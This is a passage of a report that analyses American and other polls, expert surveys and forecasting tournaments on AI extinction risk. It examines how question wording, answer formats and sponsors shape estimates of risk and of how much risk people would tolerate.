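In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent too slow. The CBS News results showed that people can want a slower pace without wanting development to end.

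Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. At most 23 per cent together chose the other two options.

Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Forty-eight per cent agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. This pause is fairly easy to accept, since "good enough" suggests that people would keep the AI they already have and give up only what might come later.

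Seventy per cent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Trump voters. The gap was slightly larger on a pause, which 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters supported. Landymore reports that 40 per cent of Trump voters wanted to continue, compared with 28 per cent of Harris voters. Some of the disagreement may therefore be over what to do about the danger rather than how large it is. Trump voters may expect more from AI, worry more about China, or be following a president who opposes slowing down.

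In two polls, Americans gave more support to managing AI's risks than to competing with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which about 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Neither result shows that Americans would accept falling behind, because a respondent could favour care while assuming that the United States would keep its lead.

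### Waiting for proof of safety

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer technology away from extreme risks, published a more detailed survey in October 2025. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned enormous potential benefits and extreme risks.

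*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents said nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 per cent said "never", which leaves about 34 per cent who would wait for scientific agreement.

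Respondents who would wait for proof would accept superhuman AI once the danger was under control, while those who said "never" would refuse it even then, perhaps because they think proof is impossible or because they have other objections. Sixty-five per cent of all respondents thought that the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent said the same of potential extinction. The poll therefore doesn't show that everyone in the 30 per cent has a tolerable probability of extinction of zero.

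Respondents also saw potential benefits. Sixty-seven per cent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58 per cent thought the same about ending disease, ageing and death. For the less powerful "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled human professionals, 83 per cent thought that curing diseases was a good reason. Even so, 57 per cent thought that nobody should develop expert-level AI until it was safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

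### Rules or a ban

The AI Policy Institute, an American research group, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies on 10–11 June 2026. The options, as AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) sets them out, were these:

- No regulation: users, not developers, would be responsible for any illegal activity.
- Mandatory standards: developers of the most advanced AI would have to take safety and security measures, with guardrails to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
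- A ban: for the time being it would be illegal to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved that they would be safe.

Voters preferred the standards to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Support for a ban or pause thus depends heavily on whether people can choose something in between:

| Poll | Ban, stop or pause | Slower or regulated development | Continued development or no regulation |
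|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 48% | Not a choice | 31% |
| Quinnipiac | 30% | 47% | At most 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, ban or no regulation | 63% | Not a choice | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, ban or standards | 21% | 66% | Not a choice |
| AI Policy Institute, standards or no regulation | Not a choice | 78% | 8% |

The Public First and Quinnipiac questions differed in other ways, so the gap between 48 and 30 per cent may have several causes. The AI Policy Institute's comparison is easier to interpret because the same people considered essentially the same ban twice. At least 42 per cent of the sample must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that support for the ban was mostly a rejection of unregulated AI, which seems right.

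The survey found the same pattern for a much smaller danger. Fifty-seven per cent would ban local data centres if the only alternative was data centres without AI-specific rules. Support fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included guardrails. People don't expect a single local data centre to cause human extinction, so the appeal of a regulated option is weak evidence of how they weigh extinction in particular.

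The word "ban" may also have put people off. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. For such AI, this is close to the temporary ban, which only 21 per cent preferred to standards. At least 48 per cent of the sample agreed with the statement but chose standards over the ban.

Their answers could be consistent, because the ban covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that would be less capable than people, while the statement covered only smarter-than-human AI. A voter could want companies to keep improving their products under supervision, but to stop before building superhuman AI unless they could prove they could control it. If many voters held this view, the 66 per cent includes many people who would support a ban on the most dangerous systems.

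### Tolerance or trust in rules

The strongest sign of tolerance comes from a Quinnipiac poll. Seventy-three per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival, but only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. So at least 43 per cent of the sample were concerned but did not choose to stop, and at least 20 per cent were concerned but chose to slow down. Taken literally, slowing down would let companies keep building powerful systems before anyone could evaluate whether they were safe.

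Respondents may not have meant it so literally. To many people, "slow down" probably suggests taking enough time to do things safely. And 35 per cent of the sample were only "somewhat" concerned. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 could be somewhat concerned and want more care, but see no need to stop.

Public First's published totals don't show whether anyone tolerated a risk they considered at least moderate. In its poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, 48 per cent wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted to continue. The 31 per cent could all have come from the 37 per cent who saw little or no risk or did not give a rating. Some people probably did see a moderate risk and want to continue anyway, but the totals don't show how many.

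A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. About half the public, then, thinks that benefits can count in AI's favour. But the statement did not mention extinction, and someone who thinks benefits matter may still think that none would justify a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone.

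Many people think poorly of AI's benefits, which suggests that they don't tolerate the danger for the sake of those benefits. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, 57 per cent said that AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). In YouGov's August 2025 survey, only 13 per cent said that daily activities outside work would be harder without AI, while 51 per cent said that being without it would make no difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent expected more harm than good in their daily lives and 30 per cent wanted to stop, so at least 23 per cent expected net harm but did not choose to stop.

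Those people might be accepting a risk to humanity for the sake of future medicine and science, about which CBS News found Americans optimistic, or they might think that rules would prevent most of the harm. They can hardly be accepting the risk in return for a better daily life.

The AI Policy Institute's wording supports this last explanation. Its standards would require guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, and a trusting reader could take that to mean the guardrails would work. Someone who thinks the standards and the ban are equally safe has a reason to choose the standards, which also allow progress, so that choice doesn't show how much risk the person would tolerate.

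One difficulty with this explanation is that Americans have little confidence in the people who would have to apply the rules. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. But people can believe that strict rules would work while doubting that they will get them. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute seem to trust compulsion more than companies' good intentions. They preferred standards set by the government to those set by companies by 62 to 24 per cent, and required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65 to 22.

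Others may have rejected the ban because they thought it would fail. If other countries carried on, the United States might lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Seventy-one per cent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17 per cent gave priority to developers' freedom to innovate. A person who expected a national ban to fail might choose standards even while finding the remaining risk intolerable, because the ban would not remove it.

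About three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. People accept that approved medicines still kill some patients, so anyone who really wants AI to meet the same standard is willing to accept some harm. But respondents may have been thinking of the testing rather than the death rate, as with SARA's aviation question. Medicines also differ in that people can refuse them, which they can't do with a risk of extinction.

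Trust in rules therefore explains the preference for standards better than tolerance of the danger does, although a person can have both. None of these questions told respondents how much danger would remain under the rules. If the AI Policy Institute had told voters that its standards left a 1 per cent chance of extinction and its ban left none, far fewer than 66 per cent might have chosen the standards, and those who did would have shown that they tolerated that risk.

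## How the form of the question changes the answer

In 2023, the American think tank Rethink Priorities twice asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In April, people chose from a list of phrases, and an estimated 66 per cent of US adults picked "not at all likely". In June, people gave a percentage, and the median answer was 15 per cent. Both questions asked people to estimate the risk. Researchers have studied how format affects such estimates much more than how it affects answers about the highest risk people would tolerate. But questions about tolerable risk use the same phrases, scales and small numbers, so they are open to the same distortions.

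### Two surveys in one spring

Rethink Priorities surveyed very similar samples, 2,444 adults in April and 2,407 in June. It recruited both through the paid online platform Prolific and used the same statistical method to make the results represent the country. The surveys clearly differed in the form of the answer and the period covered. The April survey asked about the next 10 years and the next 50, and the June survey asked about the 77 years up to 2100.

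The 66 per cent who said "not at all likely" were probably answering the ten-year question, although Rethink Priorities later quoted the figure without a time frame. In April, 9 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50. If the 66 per cent referred to 10 years, up to 25 per cent could have answered "only slightly likely", which is more plausible than the maximum of 12 per cent if it referred to 50 years.

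The different periods could then explain much of the contrast. If the danger is the same every year, a 15 per cent risk by 2100 is equivalent to about 2 per cent over ten years, which plenty of people would call "not at all likely". The periods probably can't explain all of it, because 66 per cent gave that answer and only half the population put the risk by 2100 at 15 per cent or less. If opinion was the same in both months, some people with estimates above 15 per cent must have said "not at all likely" about the next decade. With a constant yearly risk, they would be describing a chance of more than 1 in 50 of extinction by 2033. The answers fit together better if people expected most of the danger to come late in the century.

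A real change of opinion is a less likely explanation. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in the same way in both surveys, and the share who worried little or not at all fell only from 72 to 68 per cent. However, the June questionnaire showed people a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anyone who read it before estimating the risk may have given a higher figure.

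The June result also depends heavily on which average is used. The mean was 26 per cent, the median 15 per cent and the most common answer about 1 per cent, while an estimated 13 per cent of adults would answer exactly zero. One person who says 90 per cent adds as much to the mean as ninety people who say 1 per cent. A journalist could truthfully report any of the three as what Americans think. Rethink Priorities advises showing the whole distribution instead.

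Phrases avoid false precision, but people attach different numbers to the same phrase. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. As he recalls it, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15 per cent, which someone else might call terrifying.

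### What a scale cannot record

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* used a slider on which a voter who put the chance of extinction at one in a million had to answer 0 or 1 per cent. An answer of 1 per cent would be 10,000 times their actual estimate. If ten out of 100 such voters chose 1 per cent and the rest chose 0, the average would be 0.1 per cent, a thousand times what any of them believed.

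An answer of zero on that slider is also hard to interpret. The slider started at zero, so a zero could come from someone who was certain that AI would never cause extinction, thought the chance was tiny, or was in a hurry. The 396 voters took a median of about ten minutes to answer 36 slider questions and several others, an average of at most about 17 seconds per slider.

GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, which asked Americans about various global dangers, used even coarser ranges on one scale, where the lowest was "less than 5% chance" and was recorded as 2.5 per cent. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used the same lowest range and midpoint. This rounding matters little for a risk such as a major flood, but if a respondent puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, the recorded figure is 25,000 times larger and above the lowest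 expert estimate that Noetel quotes.

A list of options can also suggest an answer. In March 2023, Public First asked 2,052 US adults to choose from six probabilities that advanced AI would cause extinction in the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) gives the median as 1 per cent, the third-lowest option. Three months later, the median in Rethink Priorities' survey was 15 per cent. The difference in period can't explain the gap, because Public First asked about the longer period. Respondents who have never thought about the question may assume that a sensible answer lies near the middle of the list.

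### Odds instead of percentages

A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities more room. Each step changes the probability by a factor of ten, so 1 in 100 is as far from 1 in 1,000 as 1 in a million is from 1 in 10 million. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for explaining such numbers to the public, defines the score of an event with probability *p* as

−log₁₀(*p*).

A 1 per cent chance scores 2 and one in a million scores 6. The proposal also uses familiar events as landmarks, such as being struck by lightning within a year (5.4) or being dealt a royal flush (5.8). Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, as does a probability of 15 per cent, the median American estimate in June 2023 of the chance of extinction by 2100. The median respondent may not have meant that extinction was about as likely as rolling a seven.

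A logarithmic scale has no zero, because repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches it. A questionnaire that uses one needs a separate box for "no chance at all" or, in a question about limits, "no risk, however small". The box usefully separates people who would accept only an extremely small risk from people who would accept none.

The "1 in *N*" format serves a similar purpose without logarithms. In one experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 American college graduates for percentages, and their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. The institute then showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss, the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and asked them to fill in the *N*. The median fell to 1 in 30 million,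 600,000 times lower.

The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the answers. A clean test would use four groups, giving each either percentages or odds, with or without examples. The lower figure also isn't necessarily a more accurate measure of people's views. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the smallest probabilities from its list, several people chose the smallest that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was as low as the list allowed.

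By coincidence, 1 in 30 million is also Noetel's figure for the risk of dying on a flight. A researcher who compared these graduates' estimates of AI risk with a limit set at that level would find the estimates far above the limit when given as percentages and about equal to it when given as odds.

| Survey | Period | Form of answer | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | By 2100 | Percentage | 2% |
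| Same people, after seeing examples | By 2100 | 1 in *N* | 1 in 30 million |
| Public First | 100 years | Six options | 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | By 2100 | Percentage | 15% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk (extinction or permanent disempowerment) | No end date | Seven ranges | 40–60% |

Format doesn't explain every difference in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rethink Priorities both asked for percentages, used the same end date and recruited through Prolific, yet the institute's median was 2 per cent and Rethink Priorities' was 15 per cent. The institute's respondents were all graduates and also estimated other dangers, either of which could have lowered their answers. The Harvard audience was self-selected and was told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

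Medians can also jump when only a few people change their answers. *The case for reducing existential risk* describes surveys by Spencer Greenberg about the chance of extinction from any cause within 50 years. His first survey had a median of 1 in 10 million, and the highest median among three repeats was 1 in 100. If 51 people in a hundred say 1 in 10 million and 49 say 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 10 million, but it becomes 1 in 100 if two of the 51 switch to 1 in 100. When answers are this spread out, the share of people below a fixed threshold is steadier than the median. Even in Greenberg's survey with the highest median, 39 per cent put the chance below 1 in 10,000.

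People generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5 per cent", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). If the same holds for smaller risks, more Australians would have refused SARA's bargain had the chance of catastrophe been worded as "1 in 100". Odds are also easy to misread, because a larger *N* in "1 in *N*" means a smaller risk. The paper recommends giving a number in more than one format, for instance "a 1 per cent chance, or 1 in every 100".

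Researchers can test which format produces more accurate estimates by asking about things with known answers, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger's colleagues have begun doing this, and early results suggest that some formats work better than others. Researchers can't use this method for tolerable probabilities, because there is no correct answer to how much risk a person should accept. They can only check whether people give the same limit when the format changes.

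### When the answer is zero

Some people who want zero risk may be overvaluing the complete removal of a risk, which is known as zero-risk bias. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther, in *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites. One site caused eight cases of cancer a year and the other caused four. Two of the plans each prevented six cases in total. The third prevented five, including all four at the smaller site, yet 42 per cent of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others.

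AI could be like the smaller site. If advanced AI helped to prevent pandemics or nuclear war, a policy that removed every risk from AI might leave humanity in greater danger overall, but zero-risk bias would make it popular anyway. A pollster could test for the bias by offering one group a cut from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent and another an equal cut from 4.5 per cent to zero. SARA tested only the cut to 0.5 per cent, and 80 per cent of respondents supported a ten-year delay to achieve it, even though some risk would remain.

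Other people who answer zero may be unwilling to accept any risk of extinction in exchange for benefits. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca asked people whether acts such as destroying natural forests so that species die out for good would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Some respondents said that an act was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits, which is what makes a value "protected". These respondents also tended to say that the amount of damage made no difference to how wrong the act was.

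Preventing human extinction is an obvious candidate for a protected value. A person who writes "0 per cent" may mean that no company has the right to gamble with everybody's life. That objection would be the same at 1 in 100 and at 1 in a billion, and longer lives or cheaper energy would not answer it. The same person may live calmly with the risk of an asteroid strike, and not want governments to spend every available dollar on preventing one, because nobody is imposing that risk. Their answer makes sense as a moral refusal, but it doesn't give regulators a usable numerical limit. A limit of zero would forbid almost any new technology, since nobody can prove that a technology adds no risk.

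In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner found that people often abandoned refusals of this kind when the harm was unlikely and small compared with the benefit. Extinction is never a small harm, however unlikely, so their result may not apply to it. Pollsters could learn how many people who answer zero are really refusing by asking them whether they would accept a one-in-a-billion risk, and then why.

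### Answers that cost nothing

The gamble is imaginary, so respondents take no risk by accepting it and don't lose 20 years of life by refusing it. For ordinary goods, researchers can compare what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) reviewed 28 studies that made this comparison and found that the typical hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. That error is modest compared with the factor of 600,000 in the odds experiment, but researchers can't make the same comparison for extinction.

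Some people's estimates don't seem to match how much they worry. In June 2023, half of American adults put the chance of extinction at 15 per cent or more, while 68 per cent worried in daily life only a little or not at all about AI's effects, so at least 18 per cent did both. They might think worrying is pointless, or they might have given a number only because someone asked for one. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, call answers given for that second reason "pseudo-opinions" and warn that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject may collect them.

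### Wording, order and sponsors

In April 2023, YouGov tested directly whether wording had swayed one of its results. Its earlier poll had found 69 per cent of Americans in favour of a six-month pause on some AI development and 13 per cent against. But the question had first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". In a new poll of 1,000 citizens, YouGov randomly assigned each person one of three versions:

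| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original, with the leaders' warning | 61% | 19% |
| Warning plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With about 330 people per version, chance could easily produce a gap of four points, so the test rules out a large effect of wording but not a small one. The result for the original wording fell eight points between the two polls, which is more than chance would normally produce. By the second poll, the leaders' letter was less recent, the sample was citizens rather than all adults, and YouGov had moved the question to after those about human extinction. Any of these changes may have affected the result more than the arguments did.

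Naming a danger also changes the answer. In the same poll, 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, even though the general worry ought to be at least as common as the specific one. People seem to fear extinction more easily when they can picture a cause, so a poll that asks only about AI may produce more concern than people would express unprompted.

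Even identical wording can produce different results. Three polls in June and July 2023 asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. AI Impacts lists agreement of 59 per cent for Rethink Priorities, 55 per cent for YouGov's own poll and 70 per cent for a poll that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. The two YouGov polls differed by 15 points even though the same company ran both. The institute's poll covered voters rather than all adults, and it had people read brief arguments about several AI policies, which could have influenced their answers if the arguments came before the statement.

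A sponsor can also influence results through the answers it offers. In the institute's poll, 28 per cent thought it extremely likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 25 per cent very likely and 33 per cent somewhat likely, while 7 per cent chose "not at all". Three of these four answers count as agreement, and the announcement reproduced in Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reported that more than four in five voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Sponsors may also leave disappointing polls unpublished. AI Impacts gives that warning about Rethink Priorities too, so Rethink Priorities' surveys are not a neutral standard for judging the others.

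Nearly all these polls used opt-in panels, and it isn't clear whether these panels overstate or understate concern about AI. In YouGov's poll, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them, so a panel with too many technology enthusiasts would overstate concern. But in Rethink Priorities' April survey, people who rarely used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent users, which suggests that such a panel would understate it. Weighting that survey by internet use made little difference to the results, although no online survey can reach the 7 per cent or so of Americans who never go online.

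### What survives a change of wording

Some findings still recur. More Americans supported a pause than opposed it in all three of YouGov's versions, in its earlier poll, and in Rethink Priorities' April survey, which mentioned leaders on both sides and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Support ranged from 51 to 69 per cent, so no single percentage is very reliable, but support was always at least twice the opposition. YouGov also changed the context of its question about AI ending humanity, placing AI among eight other dangers and letting people say that such an end was impossible. The share who were concerned was 46 per cent both before and after the change.

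A person who would accept a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction from AI in one question format and one in a million in another has no exact limit, but would refuse a 2 per cent risk in either. If most people's answers vary like this, a regulator can't use them to set an exact limit, but can still learn that most people consider a risk of several per cent too high. Asking for percentages may also make the public look more tolerant than it is, because someone with a limit of one in a million will often round it up to 1 per cent if the only alternative is zero.

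So far, the evidence that this preference recurs is weaker for limits than for the pause. SARA's answers all came from the same group of Australians, and they conflict if each is read as a number. A stronger test would describe the same risk and benefit to randomly chosen groups in several countries, giving the risk as a percentage to some groups and as odds to others. If a majority in every group refused a 2 per cent risk, the finding would not depend on whether people can tell one in a million from one in a billion.

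## What experts estimate and how large the gap is

Experts' estimates of AI's risks differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the size of the gap between those risks and what the public would accept depends on which estimate is used. Noetel claims that AI is 4,000 times riskier than Australians want, based on comparing one group's forecasts with deaths in airline accidents. With a 1 per cent limit instead of the airline standard, the same group's forecast of catastrophe is about twice the limit, and its forecast of extinction is below it.

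### The latest surveys of experts

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast AI's effects. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people died within five years. They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

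| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. An expert who thought the two speeds equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 6 per cent.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first.

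Most experts on the panel expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public gave 35 per cent. So the public is not always more pessimistic than experts, even though Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15 per cent in June 2023.

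Another recent study produced much higher figures, largely because it set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

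The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
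| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual opinions varied much more, and experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the catastrophic level.

These percentages can't be added together because a pandemic that someone started with an AI-designed virus could count under both of the first two headings. The researchers did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen. Some of the risks are also far removed from extinction. Experts gave environmental harm a 12 per cent chance of reaching catastrophe even with precautions, and one cited the energy and resources that large models consume.

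The researchers say their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. But their highest figure is at least 60 times the tournament forecasts they cite for comparison, which were 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of that difference probably comes from the tournament's higher threshold of about 800 million deaths. The Delphi panel may also have leaned towards concern, because some experts nominated themselves and all rated risks in their own specialism.

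Neil Thompson, one of the MIT researchers, said that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat such risks as intolerable, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). That is surely true of a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths in five years, but less obviously true of a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 billion, a loss that a hurricane can also cause.

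In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Like the public's answers to similar questions, this result can't be converted into a probability.

### Estimates from prominent individuals

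The estimate that caused the most alarm in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In September, he said his personal view was that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within the next decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). A 10 per cent risk over ten years is equivalent to about 1 per cent a year, and at that rate the total risk by 2100 would exceed 50 per cent. Hubinger may not expect the rate to stay constant, since humanity might learn to control AI if it survives the decade.

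Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. She also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which makes the claim more extreme by shortening the period from ten years to about four.

Other well-known figures are similar in size but differ in what they measure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, and Elon Musk as giving a risk of up to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei's 25 per cent was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given a much higher figure of 99.99 per cent. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a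 wild guess".

Journalists quote these people partly because their numbers are striking, so their estimates are poor evidence of what experts in general think. Whole groups can be unrepresentative too. At a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times the median in the best-known survey of AI researchers as a whole.

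### The 2023 survey and its critics

For that survey, researchers contacted around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 of them responded, or about 15 per cent. The main question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. On one of the two alternative versions of the question, the median was 10 per cent.

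Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines able to outperform humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every AI researcher expects.

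That assumption can greatly change an estimate. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 5 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction, puts the overall risk at 1 per cent. If the question assumes the machine exists, the same person would answer 5 per cent. Dietterich's objection applies less to the main extinction question, which was about future advances in AI and did not require respondents to assume that such a machine would exist.

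Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether AI researchers were concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. In a longer defence in 2025, she argued that worried researchers had not distorted the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question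 reached the end.

Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn others about the subject, so this is a convincing answer to the charge of self-selection.

But it gives some support to another of Dietterich's criticisms, that most respondents did not analyse the risk carefully. The lowest category included people who could not remember ever thinking about the subject. If their answers look much like everyone else's, 5 per cent may often mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace accepts that the figures are rough estimates. She thinks they are still useful because they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and she is right that they disprove it.

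### Forecasters and AI experts in a tournament

Noetel's multiples seem to come from an older source, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists forecast a range of global dangers. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, which is slightly broader than the death of every human being. The median forecasts for AI were these:

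| Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9 per cent and of human extinction at 1 per cent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Specialists in particular risks estimated 20 and 6 per cent. Months before the release of ChatGPT, both groups thought that AI accounted for a substantial part of the total risk.

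In the range of 2 to 12 per cent, the lower estimate came from superforecasters and the higher one from AI experts. Noetel describes the people behind the range as having proven track records in prediction tournaments. This is true of the superforecasters, but the AI experts took part because they knew the subject. The superforecasters earned their reputation with short-term predictions, and nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction over 75 years.

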